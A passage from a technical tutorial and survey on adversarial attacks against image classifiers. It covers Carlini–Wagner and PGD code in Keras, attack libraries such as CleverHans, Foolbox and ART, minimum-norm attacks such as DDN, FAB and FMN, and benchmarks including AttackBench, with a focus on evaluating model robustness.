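        with tf.GradientTape(watch_accessed_variables=False) as tape:
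            tape.watch(w)
            adv = (tf.tanh(w) + 1) / 2
            dist = tf.reduce_sum((adv - x) ** 2, axis=[1, 2, 3])
            gap = margin(model(adv, training=False), target)
            loss = tf.reduce_sum(dist + c * tf.maximum(gap, -kappa))
        hit = (gap < -kappa) & (dist < best_dist)
        best = tf.where(hit[:, None, None, None], adv, best)
        best_dist = tf.where(hit, dist, best_dist)
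        adam.apply_gradients([(tape.gradient(loss, w), w)])
    return best, best_dist
```

`w` is a `tf.Variable` because a Keras optimiser updates variables in place. The tanh line turns `w` into a valid image. `target` holds the chosen wrong labels, and `loss` is the attack's objective, summed over the batch.

The function keeps the closest successful image for each member of the batch. A distance of infinity means none succeeded. Adam stores separate running averages for every pixel value, so the images do not affect one another. Each run needs a new optimiser because an old one would carry over averages from the previous run.

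The factor of 0.999 affects how quickly the attack can change black pixels, which matters for MNIST, where most pixels are black. A black pixel would need a w of minus infinity, so the code starts it 0.13 of a grey level above black. A factor of 0.999999 would start it closer to black, at w = −7.25, but raising the pixel by one grey level would mean moving w to −2.77. Adam usually moves a variable by no more than the learning rate in one step, so this would take about 450 steps at a rate of 0.01. With 0.999, w starts at −3.80 and needs about 100 steps.

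The search for `c` calls this function in a loop. `c` is a vector with one value per image, so a single run can test a different value on each. For every image, the search records the largest `c` that failed and the smallest that succeeded, then tries the midpoint, or multiplies `c` by ten if no value has succeeded yet.

Suppose the search starts at c = 1 for two images. For the first, the attack succeeds at 1, fails at 0.5 and succeeds at 0.75, so the next value is 0.625. For the second, it fails at 1 and succeeds at 10, so the next value is 5.5. The search should keep the successful image closest to the original across all runs, because the smallest successful c does not always give the smallest perturbation. The CleverHans report notes that fixing c makes the attack faster, but the result then depends on whether that value suits each image.

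### How much computation each attack needs

The number of gradients per image gives a rough comparison that does not depend on the hardware. The last column assumes a computer that calculates 1,000 image gradients per second.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 10 seconds |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 3 minutes |
| Carlini and Wagner, 1,000 steps, one c | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
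| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Carlini and Wagner, 1,000 steps, ten values of c | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| Carlini and Wagner, 10,000 steps, 20 values of c | 200,000 | 23 days |

The last row lists the settings Carlini and Wagner used to compare their seven objectives. The `pgd` function above computes one extra gradient per restart.

### Checks for a multi-step attack

The next piece of code runs PGD for different numbers of steps on one batch of images with flat integer labels:

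```python
x, y = next(iter(test_data))

def loss_and_accuracy(images):
    logits = model(images, training=False)
    right = tf.cast(margin(logits, y) < 0, tf.float32)
    return float(loss_fn(y, logits)) / len(y), float(tf.reduce_mean(right))

for steps in (1, 5, 20, 100):
    tf.random.set_seed(0)
    adv = pgd(model, x, y, 8 / 255, steps=steps)
    saved = tf.round(adv * 255) / 255
    levels = 255 * float(tf.reduce_max(tf.abs(adv - x)))
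    print(steps, levels, loss_and_accuracy(adv), loss_and_accuracy(saved))
```

`levels` is the largest change in grey levels. It should not exceed 8, except by rounding error in the last decimal places. For an ℓ2 attack, the equivalent check is the largest value of `length(adv - x)`.

The mean loss should rise with the number of steps and then level off. Setting the same seed before each run gives every run the same random start, so a 20-step attack repeats the 5-step attack and then continues. Accuracy therefore cannot go up from one row to the next, except when tiny numerical differences make the runs diverge. If it goes up by more than an image or two, the code is probably discarding successes.

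Accuracy should also approach zero when the budget is very large. With ε = 1, PGD can change an image into any other image, so `accuracy(model, test_data, pgd, 1.0)` should return a value close to 0.

The last two numbers are the loss and accuracy after rounding to 8 bits, and they should be close to the unrounded ones. If the ℓ∞ budget is k/255 for a whole number k, rounding cannot push a pixel's change over the budget when the original is an ordinary 8-bit photograph. With a budget of 0.03, which is 7.65 grey levels, a change of 7.6 levels would round to 8 and exceed it.

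Carlini and Wagner's images need this check most, because the attack stops just past the decision boundary. Even without rounding, the label may not be stable there. According to the notes for Foolbox 1.4.0, in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, a deterministic model can give different labels for an image very close to the boundary, because a computer may add the same numbers in a different order. A small positive `kappa` leaves a margin for such differences.

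### Two tutorials that use Adam

In 2020, PyImageSearch published a Keras lesson that uses a photograph of a pig to attack ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network labels the original photograph "hog" with 99.97% confidence. Its *Targeted adversarial attacks with Keras and TensorFlow* (2020) followed a week later, with a Lakeland terrier as the target class. Both lessons start with δ = 0 and update it with Adam.

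| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that Adam minimises | −L("hog") | L("Lakeland terrier") − L("hog") |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Steps | 50 | 500 |
| Stated ε | 2/255 | 2/255 |
| New label | Wombat, 100.00% | Lakeland terrier, 54.82% |

PyImageSearch credits TensorFlow's FGSM tutorial as its inspiration, but its untargeted lesson is closer to PGD. It raises the same cross-entropy loss over many steps and is meant to clip δ after each one. Unlike PGD, it uses Adam instead of sign steps and has no random start. The attack library Foolbox includes a method of this kind called AdamPGD.

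The clipping in both lessons does not work. After each step, the code runs this line:

```python
delta.assign_add(clip_eps(delta, eps=EPS))
```

`clip_eps` returns a clipped copy of δ, but `assign_add` adds this copy to δ instead of replacing δ with it. The pixels run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2/255 is only 0.0078 of a grey level, and if a pixel has changed by 3 levels, the faulty line increases the change to 3.0078. Only the number of steps limits the total change. In the untargeted lesson, Adam moves each value by up to about 0.1 levels per step and the faulty line adds up to 0.0078, so 50 steps can produce a change of about 5.4 levels, roughly 700 times the stated budget. The same calculation for the targeted lesson gives about 6.4 levels, roughly 800 times the budget.

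In the targeted lesson, the faulty line also interferes with the direction of the attack. It can push a pixel away from its original value by 0.0078 levels per step, while Adam usually moves it back by no more than 0.005. A pixel that starts to get brighter therefore rarely ends up darker than it began, even if the gradient later changes sign. The first gradient largely determines whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, as in FGSM, and the remaining steps mostly adjust the size of the change.

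A budget of two grey levels would require these lines instead:

```python
delta.assign(tf.clip_by_value(delta, -2.0, 2.0))
delta.assign(tf.clip_by_value(baseImage + delta, 0.0, 255.0) - baseImage)
```

The second line keeps every pixel in the valid range. The lessons clip the pixels only when they save the image, and then test the label on the unclipped, unrounded version. Saving also drops the fractions, so a pixel of 100 that has changed by −0.2 becomes 99, and one that has changed by 0.9 goes back to 100. The saved image therefore differs from the one that fooled the network, and may not fool it.

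Clipping in Keras's cross-entropy also limits these attacks. In the untargeted lesson, the printed loss falls to −16.118 by step 40 and stays there. This is the logarithm of 10⁻⁷, the lowest probability the clipped cross-entropy can use, so the last steps had almost no gradient to follow. The targeted attack nearly had the same problem at the start. Its first printed loss implies that the network gave "Lakeland terrier" a probability less than 1% above that minimum. If the probability had been slightly below the minimum, the target term would have given practically no gradient.

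The targeted loss resembles Carlini and Wagner's objective. Subtracting one cross-entropy from another cancels the softmax denominator:

−log p_t − (−log p_y) = log p_y − log p_t = z_y − z_t

While neither probability is at the floor, the attack therefore minimises the hog logit minus the terrier logit. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the target logit with the largest of the others. The lesson's loss ignores every class except the hog and terrier, which probably explains why the network was only 54.82% confident in the terrier. At step 480, the loss was −10.98, so the terrier was about 58,000 times as probable as the hog, and nearly all the remaining 45% must have gone to other classes. The lesson also leaves out Carlini and Wagner's distance term, tanh mapping and search over c, so it does not look for a small perturbation.

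### Keras with JAX or PyTorch

Keras 3 can run on JAX or PyTorch instead of TensorFlow, but it has no gradient function that works with all three, so the attack code has to replace `tf.GradientTape` with the backend's own method. In both examples below, `loss_fn` is the same summed loss from `keras.losses`.

JAX turns a function into another function that returns its derivative:

```python
import jax

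def total_loss(x, labels):
    return loss_fn(labels, model(x, training=False))

grad = jax.grad(total_loss)(x, labels)
```

By default, `jax.grad` differentiates with respect to the first argument, which here is the image. The function must return a single number, so it has to sum the losses over the batch. `jax.jit` can compile the gradient function, but the compiled version keeps the weights `model` had when it was compiled, so the attack would still use the old weights after further training. `tf.function` does not have this problem. In JAX, passing the weights as arguments through Keras's `stateless_call` method solves it.

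PyTorch records operations on any tensor marked as needing a gradient:

```python
import torch

x = x.detach().clone().requires_grad_(True)
loss = loss_fn(labels, model(x, training=False))
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)
```

The first line copies the image without its history from earlier steps. Calling `loss.backward()` would also work, but it adds to the gradients stored for the weights, so an adversarial training loop would have to clear them before updating the model.

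The other parts of PGD can use `keras.ops`, which provides functions such as `sign`, `minimum`, `maximum` and `where` for every backend. Random numbers can come from `keras.random`. To choose the backend, the program has to set the environment variable `KERAS_BACKEND` before it imports Keras.

Old attack code may fail in Keras 3 even with TensorFlow as the backend. According to a Keras list of changes, version 3 removed the `compat.v1` interfaces, which TensorFlow 1 programs used. Code that opens a session to run an attack therefore needs to be rewritten or run with an older version of Keras.

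### CleverHans

Attack libraries save a researcher from writing these loops. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* gives another reason to use one: high accuracy under a home-made attack may mean only that the attack was weak. Version 2.1.0, written for TensorFlow 1, includes FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, the momentum method, L-BFGS, JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner ℓ2 attack. It also includes the elastic net attack, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's objective, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from small random changes to the image.

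The user wraps the model in a small `Model` class, and a ready-made wrapper exists for Keras `Sequential` models. Most attacks have a `generate()` function that returns part of a TensorFlow graph, which the program must run in a session to get the adversarial image. This design does not work with Keras 3, but CleverHans 4.0.0, from 2021, provides attacks for TensorFlow 2, PyTorch and JAX.

The report prints the FGSM formula as

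x + ε · ∇_x J

where J is the loss, and leaves out the sign function. For a gradient of (2, −3, 6) and a budget of 0.07, the printed formula gives a perturbation of (0.14, −0.21, 0.42), which breaks the ℓ∞ limit. For a gradient a million times smaller, it would leave the image almost unchanged. Anyone implementing FGSM from the report should add the sign.

Its advice on comparing results is more useful. Researchers should report the library version, the attack and all its settings. The project increases the major version number when it fixes a bug that has affected published accuracy figures, so results from versions 2.0 and 2.1 should be comparable, but results from versions 2 and 3 may not be.

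### Foolbox

Foolbox has model wrappers for TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, and one for models that work on NumPy arrays. Each takes the model and its `bounds`, the lowest and highest valid pixel values. The three framework wrappers also accept preprocessing settings. For the Keras model above, which already contains its preprocessing, a PGD attack is short:

```python
import foolbox as fb

wrapped = fb.TensorFlowModel(model, bounds=(0, 1))
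attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD(abs_stepsize=2 / 255, steps=20)
raw, clipped, fooled = attack(wrapped, x, y, epsilons=8 / 255)
```

The attack returns the raw images, the images clipped to the budget, and a true or false value for whether each clipped image fooled the model. Version 3 replaced the library's NumPy code with EagerPy, so the same attack can run directly on TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX tensors.

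The exact version of Foolbox (2022) matters because AdamPGD, added in version 3.3.2, did not use Adam until version 3.3.3, according to Ecosyste.ms. Version 3.3.3 also began checking that images lie within the stated bounds, which catches many pixel-scale errors. Version 3.3.4 added MI-FGSM and a wrapper for expectation over transformation, according to Safety CLI.

Foolbox 3.3.4 was still the latest version in May 2026, about two years after its release. The library's instructions list TensorFlow 2.6.3 as a tested version, which is older than Keras 3. Foolbox may well work with newer versions, but users should first check that the wrapped model's accuracy on unaltered images matches the original model's.

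### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) began at IBM Research. Its documentation lists support for tables, audio and video as well as images, and for object detection as well as classification. ART also covers poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and extraction, in which an attacker copies a model. Cankurt, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences.

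A user has to wrap the model in a classifier object before attacking it. The usual choice for a Keras model on TensorFlow 2 is `TensorFlowV2Classifier`, which PyUp describes as accepting any callable model:

```python
from art.estimators.classification import TensorFlowV2Classifier
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent

classifier = TensorFlowV2Classifier(
    model=model, nb_classes=1000, input_shape=(224, 224, 3),
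    loss_object=loss_fn, clip_values=(0.0, 1.0))
attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    classifier, eps=8 / 255, eps_step=2 / 255, max_iter=20,
    num_random_init=1)
adv = attack.generate(x=x.numpy(), y=y.numpy())
```

`clip_values` does the same job as Foolbox's `bounds`. According to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators*, the default preprocessing is (0, 1), which subtracts 0 from each pixel and divides by 1, so it changes nothing. Without `num_random_init=1`, ART's PGD starts from the original image, which makes it the basic iterative method. ART takes and returns NumPy arrays, so the program must convert the result before passing it to TensorFlow functions.

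ART version 1.20.0 ended support for TensorFlow 1 and for MXNet, another machine-learning framework, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, but ART's documentation home page still lists MXNet. Cankurt dates the next version, 1.20.1, to July 2025, and it is the newest version listed in Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Developers last changed the code on 12 December 2025, according to a June 2026 copy of OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*. As of mid-2026, ART had therefore been maintained more recently than Foolbox, although neither library had a new release that year.

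### Neural Structured Learning

The `AdversarialRegularization` class in Neural Structured Learning, a TensorFlow library, is for training models rather than attacking them. It wraps a Keras model and adds a second loss, computed on perturbed copies of the images, to the ordinary one. The user chooses the size and norm of the perturbation and the weight of the second loss. This is close to the adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues did with FGSM.

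The library is convenient for training but does not replace an attack library for testing. If the perturbations come from a single gradient step, high accuracy on them is weak evidence of robustness, so the trained model needs a separate test with a multi-step attack. The wrapper predates Keras 3, so a project that uses it may need the Keras 2 package.

| Library | Main use | What the user supplies | Frameworks |
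|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans 2.1.0 | Attacks and adversarial training | A model in its `Model` class | TensorFlow 1 |
| Foolbox 3.3.4 | Attacks on classifiers | A model, pixel bounds and any preprocessing | TensorFlow, PyTorch, JAX |
| ART 1.20.1 | Attacks and defences for many kinds of model | A model in a classifier wrapper, with pixel limits and a loss | TensorFlow 2, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and others |
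| Neural Structured Learning | Adversarial training | A Keras model and perturbation settings | TensorFlow |

For a Keras 3 model on TensorFlow, Foolbox needs the least extra code, while ART offers more attacks and has the more recent release. Two libraries can give different results for an attack with the same name because their default step sizes, random starts and stopping rules differ. Running the `pgd` function above with matching settings provides a simple comparison. If a library's attack leaves accuracy much higher than `pgd` does at the same ε, the wrapper's pixel limits and preprocessing are the first settings to check.

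## Faster searches for the smallest perturbation, and tests that rank attacks, 2018 to 2026

Two classifiers can have the same robust accuracy at 8/255 and very different robust accuracy at 4/255. A fixed-budget attack detects this difference only if it is run at each budget. A minimum-norm attack needs one run, because an image fails at every budget at least as large as the smallest perturbation the attack finds for it. The Carlini and Wagner attack can do this, but slowly. From 2018, researchers developed searches that take far fewer steps, and then benchmarks that compare attacks given the same amount of computation.

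### From distances to a robustness curve

Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds these smallest ℓ∞ perturbations, in grey levels, for five invented test images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Model B | 0 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Both models mislabel the first image without any attack, so its distance is zero. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose distance d is greater than ε:

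ρ(ε) = (number of images with d > ε) / (number of images)

| Budget | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% |

The two models would score the same on a leaderboard that tests only at 8/255. Model B is better against smaller perturbations and model A against larger ones. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call the full plot of ρ against ε the robustness–perturbation curve.

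The curve is an upper bound on the true curve, as with any robust accuracy measured by an attack. The area under the curve equals the mean distance, which is 6 grey levels for model A and 6.4 for model B. Several benchmarks below use this area to score attacks or models.

### Growing and shrinking the radius

The Carlini and Wagner attack spends most of its time searching for c, the weight on misclassification. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that on MNIST the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, so no single value suits every image. Their attack, DDN, has no c. It keeps the perturbation at a set ℓ2 length ε, starting from ε = 1, and repeats these steps:

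1. Compute the cross-entropy gradient at the current image, rescale it to length α and add it to δ.
2. If the current image is adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ to a length of exactly ε.
4. Clip the image to the valid pixel range.

The attack returns the closest adversarial image it found. Because it rescales the gradient, a very confident classifier does not slow it down unless the gradient rounds to zero. The second step uses only the predicted label, so the size of the loss does not affect ε.

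With γ = 0.05, ε falls from 1 to below 0.3 after 24 reductions in a row. Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate, and each pair of one increase and one decrease multiplies ε by 1 − γ², or 0.9975. The search therefore becomes much finer without any change to its settings.

Rony and colleagues report that, in an untargeted test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took under 10 minutes and gave better results than the Carlini and Wagner attack, which took over 35 hours. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, DDN found perturbations of comparable size in about a hundredth of the iterations.

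That made DDN fast enough for adversarial training. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a DDN-trained network kept 67.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network. On MNIST at 1.5, the figures were 87.2% and 67.3%. Mądry and colleagues trained their published networks against ℓ∞ attacks, so some of the difference may come from the DDN-trained networks being trained in the same norm as the test.

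### Following the boundary back towards the original

DeepFool also needs few steps, but it stops at the first wrong label and does nothing to stay close to the original image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept its linear estimate of the nearest boundary and changed the rest. Their attack, FAB, projects two points onto the estimated boundary: the current image x_t and the original x. If d_t and d_0 are the changes that take these points to the boundary, the next image is

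x_{t+1} = clip((1 − a)(x_t + η · d_t) + a(x + η · d_0))

The weight a is ‖d_t‖ / (‖d_t‖ + ‖d_0‖), capped at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The factor η is 1.05 on these datasets, which pushes the image slightly past the boundary.

Suppose an image has two pixel values. The original is (0.2, 0.2), the current image is (0.5, 0.5), and the estimated boundary is the line where the first value is 0.6. DeepFool would move straight to (0.6, 0.5), an ℓ2 distance of 0.50 from the original. The boundary point closest to the original is (0.6, 0.2), at a distance of 0.40. If we ignore η, FAB moves to (0.6, 0.47), at a distance of about 0.48. Each further step can move the image along the boundary towards (0.6, 0.2).

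Whenever the label changes, FAB records the image, moves it a tenth of the way back to the original, and continues from there. After the last iteration, it searches in three steps along the line between the best adversarial image and the original. FAB's projection stays within the valid pixel range, whereas DeepFool projects without that limit and clips afterwards.

Croce and Hein compared attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each. The accuracies below are ℓ2 averages, and a lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The times are for 1,000 images.

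| Attack | Average robust accuracy | Time, MNIST | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 45.09% | 944 s | 3,691 s |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 44.94% | 3,825 s | 31,900 s |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 36.41% | 161 s | 1,209 s |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 35.57% | 1,613 s | 12,093 s |

PGD's times cover five separate runs, one per budget. Skipping images on which PGD already succeeded at a smaller budget could shorten these times, but Croce and Hein calculate that FAB with 10 restarts would still be significantly faster.

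The accuracy gap is partly due to one MNIST model, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, whose gradients are misleading for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks other than FAB. With those cases excluded, FAB was still best on most measures. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and FAB was stronger in ℓ1.

FAB needs no step size, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change its path. Like DeepFool, it computes a gradient for every class. The targeted version in AutoAttack avoids this by using only one wrong class per run.

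### One method for four norms

DDN works only in the ℓ2 norm, and FAB does not cover ℓ0. Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced FMN for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each iteration has two parts. The first adjusts the budget:

after a success: ε ← min((1 − γ)ε, ‖δ*‖)

after a failure: ε ← (1 + γ)ε

Here δ* is the smallest successful perturbation so far, and γ shrinks during the run. The second part takes a gradient step and projects δ so that it fits within the new budget. δ can be shorter than ε, unlike in DDN. If a perturbation of 7 grey levels succeeds while ε is 10, the budget drops to 7 immediately.

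*HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version in which ε starts at infinity, so the attack can first look for any wrong label without a limit on the perturbation's size.

FMN needs one forward and one backward pass per step and no outer search, so a 500-step run uses 1,000 passes. The Carlini and Wagner attack uses 20,000 if it tries ten values of c for 1,000 steps each. Pintor reports that FMN finds smaller perturbations in less time than earlier ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and that its results are comparable to those of the best ℓ2 attacks.

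### Sparse attacks and the pixel range

An ℓ0 attack tries to minimize the number of changed input values, but this count has no useful gradient. The 2024 attack σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth sum, Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), where σ is a small positive constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to the sum and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, so the sum is close to the number of substantial changes. The attack also resets very small changes to zero as it runs.

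The ℓ1 norm has a gradient and an exact projection, but the projection is easy to get wrong. The perturbed image must stay within both the budget and the valid pixel range. *Mind the box* (2021) uses an ℓ1 budget of 12, alongside the standard 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Because 12 is much larger than the range of a single pixel value, enforcing the valid range changes the permitted set much more in ℓ1 than in the other two norms.

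Consider three pixel values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, an ℓ1 budget of 0.6 and a proposed change of (0.8, 0.5, 0.2). Projecting onto the budget alone subtracts the same amount, 0.35, from every entry and stops at zero, which gives (0.45, 0.15, 0). The first value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping then leaves (0.1, 0.15, 0), and more than half the budget goes unused. The joint projection applies both limits together:

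δ_i = clip(sign(v_i) · max(|v_i| − λ, 0), lower_i, upper_i)

Here v is the proposed change, and the lower and upper limits come from the pixel range. The program searches for the λ that uses the whole budget. In the example, λ is 0.1, and the result is (0.1, 0.4, 0.1), which adds up to 0.6.

### Limiting each change in an ℓ1 attack

Attacks under an ℓ1 budget tend to make large changes to a few values. In October 2026, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested whether these attacks need such large changes (*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*). They kept the ℓ1 budget and also capped how much any one value could change. The cap narrows the lower and upper limits in the projection above.

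They ran three attacks on six ordinary models, which gives 18 combinations. The attacks were the ℓ1 versions of Auto-PGD and FMN, and SLIDE, which changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step. The ℓ1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap, from a list running from 64/255 down to 2/255, that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. All 18 met this condition with a cap of 32/255 or less. Some of the results were:

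| Model and data | Attack | Cap | Success, no cap | Success, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Auto-PGD | 16/255 | 96.04% | 92.65% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.80% | 88.60% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Auto-PGD | 2/255 | 97.38% | 98.26% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 89.03% | 84.99% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 63.50% | 67.25% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | FMN | 16/255 | 76.00% | 74.00% |

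With a cap of 4/255, an attack must change at least 1,275 values to use a budget of 20. Across the 18 combinations, the largest change in a typical perturbation fell by a median of 80%. Shirian and colleagues report that the capped attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. They had chosen the caps to keep at least 95%, so that figure is weak evidence by itself, and the main finding is how tight the caps could be.

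The ViT-B/16 result exposes a weakness in the comparison, because Auto-PGD's success rate rose from 63.50% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect attack could never do better with one. The uncapped attack had evidently missed many adversarial examples. Measured against 78.75%, the 4/255 cap kept only 85% of the success, below the 95% threshold.

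Shirian and colleagues checked this effect on ResNet-50 by running Auto-PGD up to five times per image. The advantage of a 64/255 cap over no cap shrank from 4 percentage points to 2.

An attack has to apply the cap on perturbation size during the search. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, clipping Auto-PGD's perturbations only after the search lowered its success rate by 45 percentage points compared with applying the cap throughout. For FMN the drop was 88 points, and only 3.83% of the clipped images still fooled the model. FMN's images lie so close to the decision boundary that removing even part of the perturbation can undo the attack.

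Adversarially trained models gave mixed results. Against two networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Auto-PGD could not keep 95% of its success under any cap. This is plausible because those networks had learned to resist many small changes, so an ℓ1 attack's remaining advantage is its ability to make a few large ones. SLIDE kept its success on the ImageNet network with a cap of 4/255, but it had fooled only 6% of the images without one.

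### AttackBench

Most papers that introduce an attack report that it beats its predecessors, but they use different models, settings and numbers of steps. Cinà and colleagues compared 20 attacks in AttackBench. They tested 102 implementations, drawn from popular attack libraries and the original authors' code, in more than 800 configurations. The attacks targeted nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025).

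AttackBench wraps each model in code that counts every forward and backward pass, and it stops every attack at the same total. Limiting iterations instead would make the comparison unfair, because some attacks use restarts or search for their own settings inside each iteration. AttackBench also keeps the best adversarial image from the whole run, even if the attack would have returned its last one.

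The optimality score compares each attack with the best result that any attack found. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance from all the attacks and builds a curve from these distances. If A* is the area under that curve, ε₀ is the budget at which it reaches zero, and A is the area under one attack's curve up to ε₀, the score is

(ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ(0) is the clean accuracy. The formula above is the one Scionis and colleagues print. Cinà and colleagues print ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ(0), but ρ(ε₀) would be zero for the best curve.

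Suppose model A's distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 are the best known. Then ε₀ is 14, ρ(0) · ε₀ is 11.2 and A* is 6. If another attack finds distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 20, its area up to 14 is 6.4, and its score is 4.8/5.2, or 0.92. An attack that never succeeds scores 0. The final ranking averages the scores over the models. A score of 1 means that no other attack in the benchmark did better, but all of them may have missed a smaller perturbation.

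Four attacks consistently scored highest: σ-zero, DDN, Auto-PGD and PDPGD, a primal-dual method that adjusts the balance between distance and misclassification as it runs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* also reports that high-scoring attacks were not always fast. VFGA was very fast because it stops early, but its success rate fell on more complex models.

Implementations of the same attack also produced significantly different results. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors, and some implementations had faults that stopped them from finishing. A poor result for an attack may therefore come from one library's code rather than from the attack itself.

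An earlier comparison, *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022), found no attack that was best overall. It split known attacks into components and recombined them. Four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four optimisers, an optional random start and an optional change of variables make 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. The paper ranked these on seven datasets by how close each came to the best combined result, taking computing time into account. The order depended heavily on the data, the norm and whether the model had undergone adversarial training. AttackBench's leaders are a good starting point for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they may not lead on other data.

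### Combining minimum-norm attacks

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used AttackBench's score to choose combinations of attacks. They started with seven minimum-norm methods: DDN, FMN, PDPGD, σ-zero, ALMA, PDGD and a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. They could also add random restarts or aim at any of the nine most likely wrong classes.

A simple procedure divided 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image among these options. At each step, it added the passes that raised the average score most per pass. Scionis and colleagues used 17 adversarially trained models to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images per model.

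Every final combination included at least three methods. The procedure added a method only if it improved the score, so each one found some smaller perturbations that the others missed. A strong attack may add little when others succeed on the same images. DDN, one of AttackBench's winners, received no passes in the ℓ2 combination.

The table compares the 12,000-pass combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the average reduction in robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget.

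| Norm | AutoAttack's score | Combination's score | Models where the combination scored at least as high | Robust accuracy lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 | −0.2 points |

The ℓ2 improvement was largest on one ImageNet model, whose accuracy at a budget of 3.0 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. In the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the usual budget.

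AutoAttack was not designed to produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. These lines can lie above the true curve, which would lower AutoAttack's score. AutoAttack stops on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so at its usual budget it averaged at most 7,006 passes per image on these models. It therefore needs fewer passes than the largest combination for a result at one budget, but not for a whole curve.

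Rankings also changed with the budget. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places across the budgets tested. Some of this movement may be due to chance, because with 1,000 images an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and many models have similar accuracies at very small or very large budgets.

Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing a budget. They divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The divisor is the same for every model, so the score ranks models by mean distance. In the invented example, it would rank model B above model A, even though model A is better at 12/255. The score weights all budgets equally, so it cannot replace the curve.

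All such scores still depend on the choice of norm. One CIFAR-10 model ranked first under ℓ∞ but sixteenth under ℓ2. Unlike AutoAttack, the combinations contain only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that these combinations do not properly test defences that mask gradients.

### Norms and human perception

All these methods measure distance with a norm, although a norm is only a rough guide to what people see. Shifting a picture of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by its full range, yet a person sees the same stripes. On a 32 by 32 colour image, the ℓ2 distance is 55.

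In 2018, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter ran online studies with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that people could see clear differences between original and altered images even when the perturbations were within commonly used budgets. The same year, Zhang and colleagues showed people an image patch with two distorted versions and asked which looked more like the original. Comparing the internal activations of a trained network predicted the answers better than ℓ2 distance did. Their measure, LPIPS, is now a common alternative to norms. Another is SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

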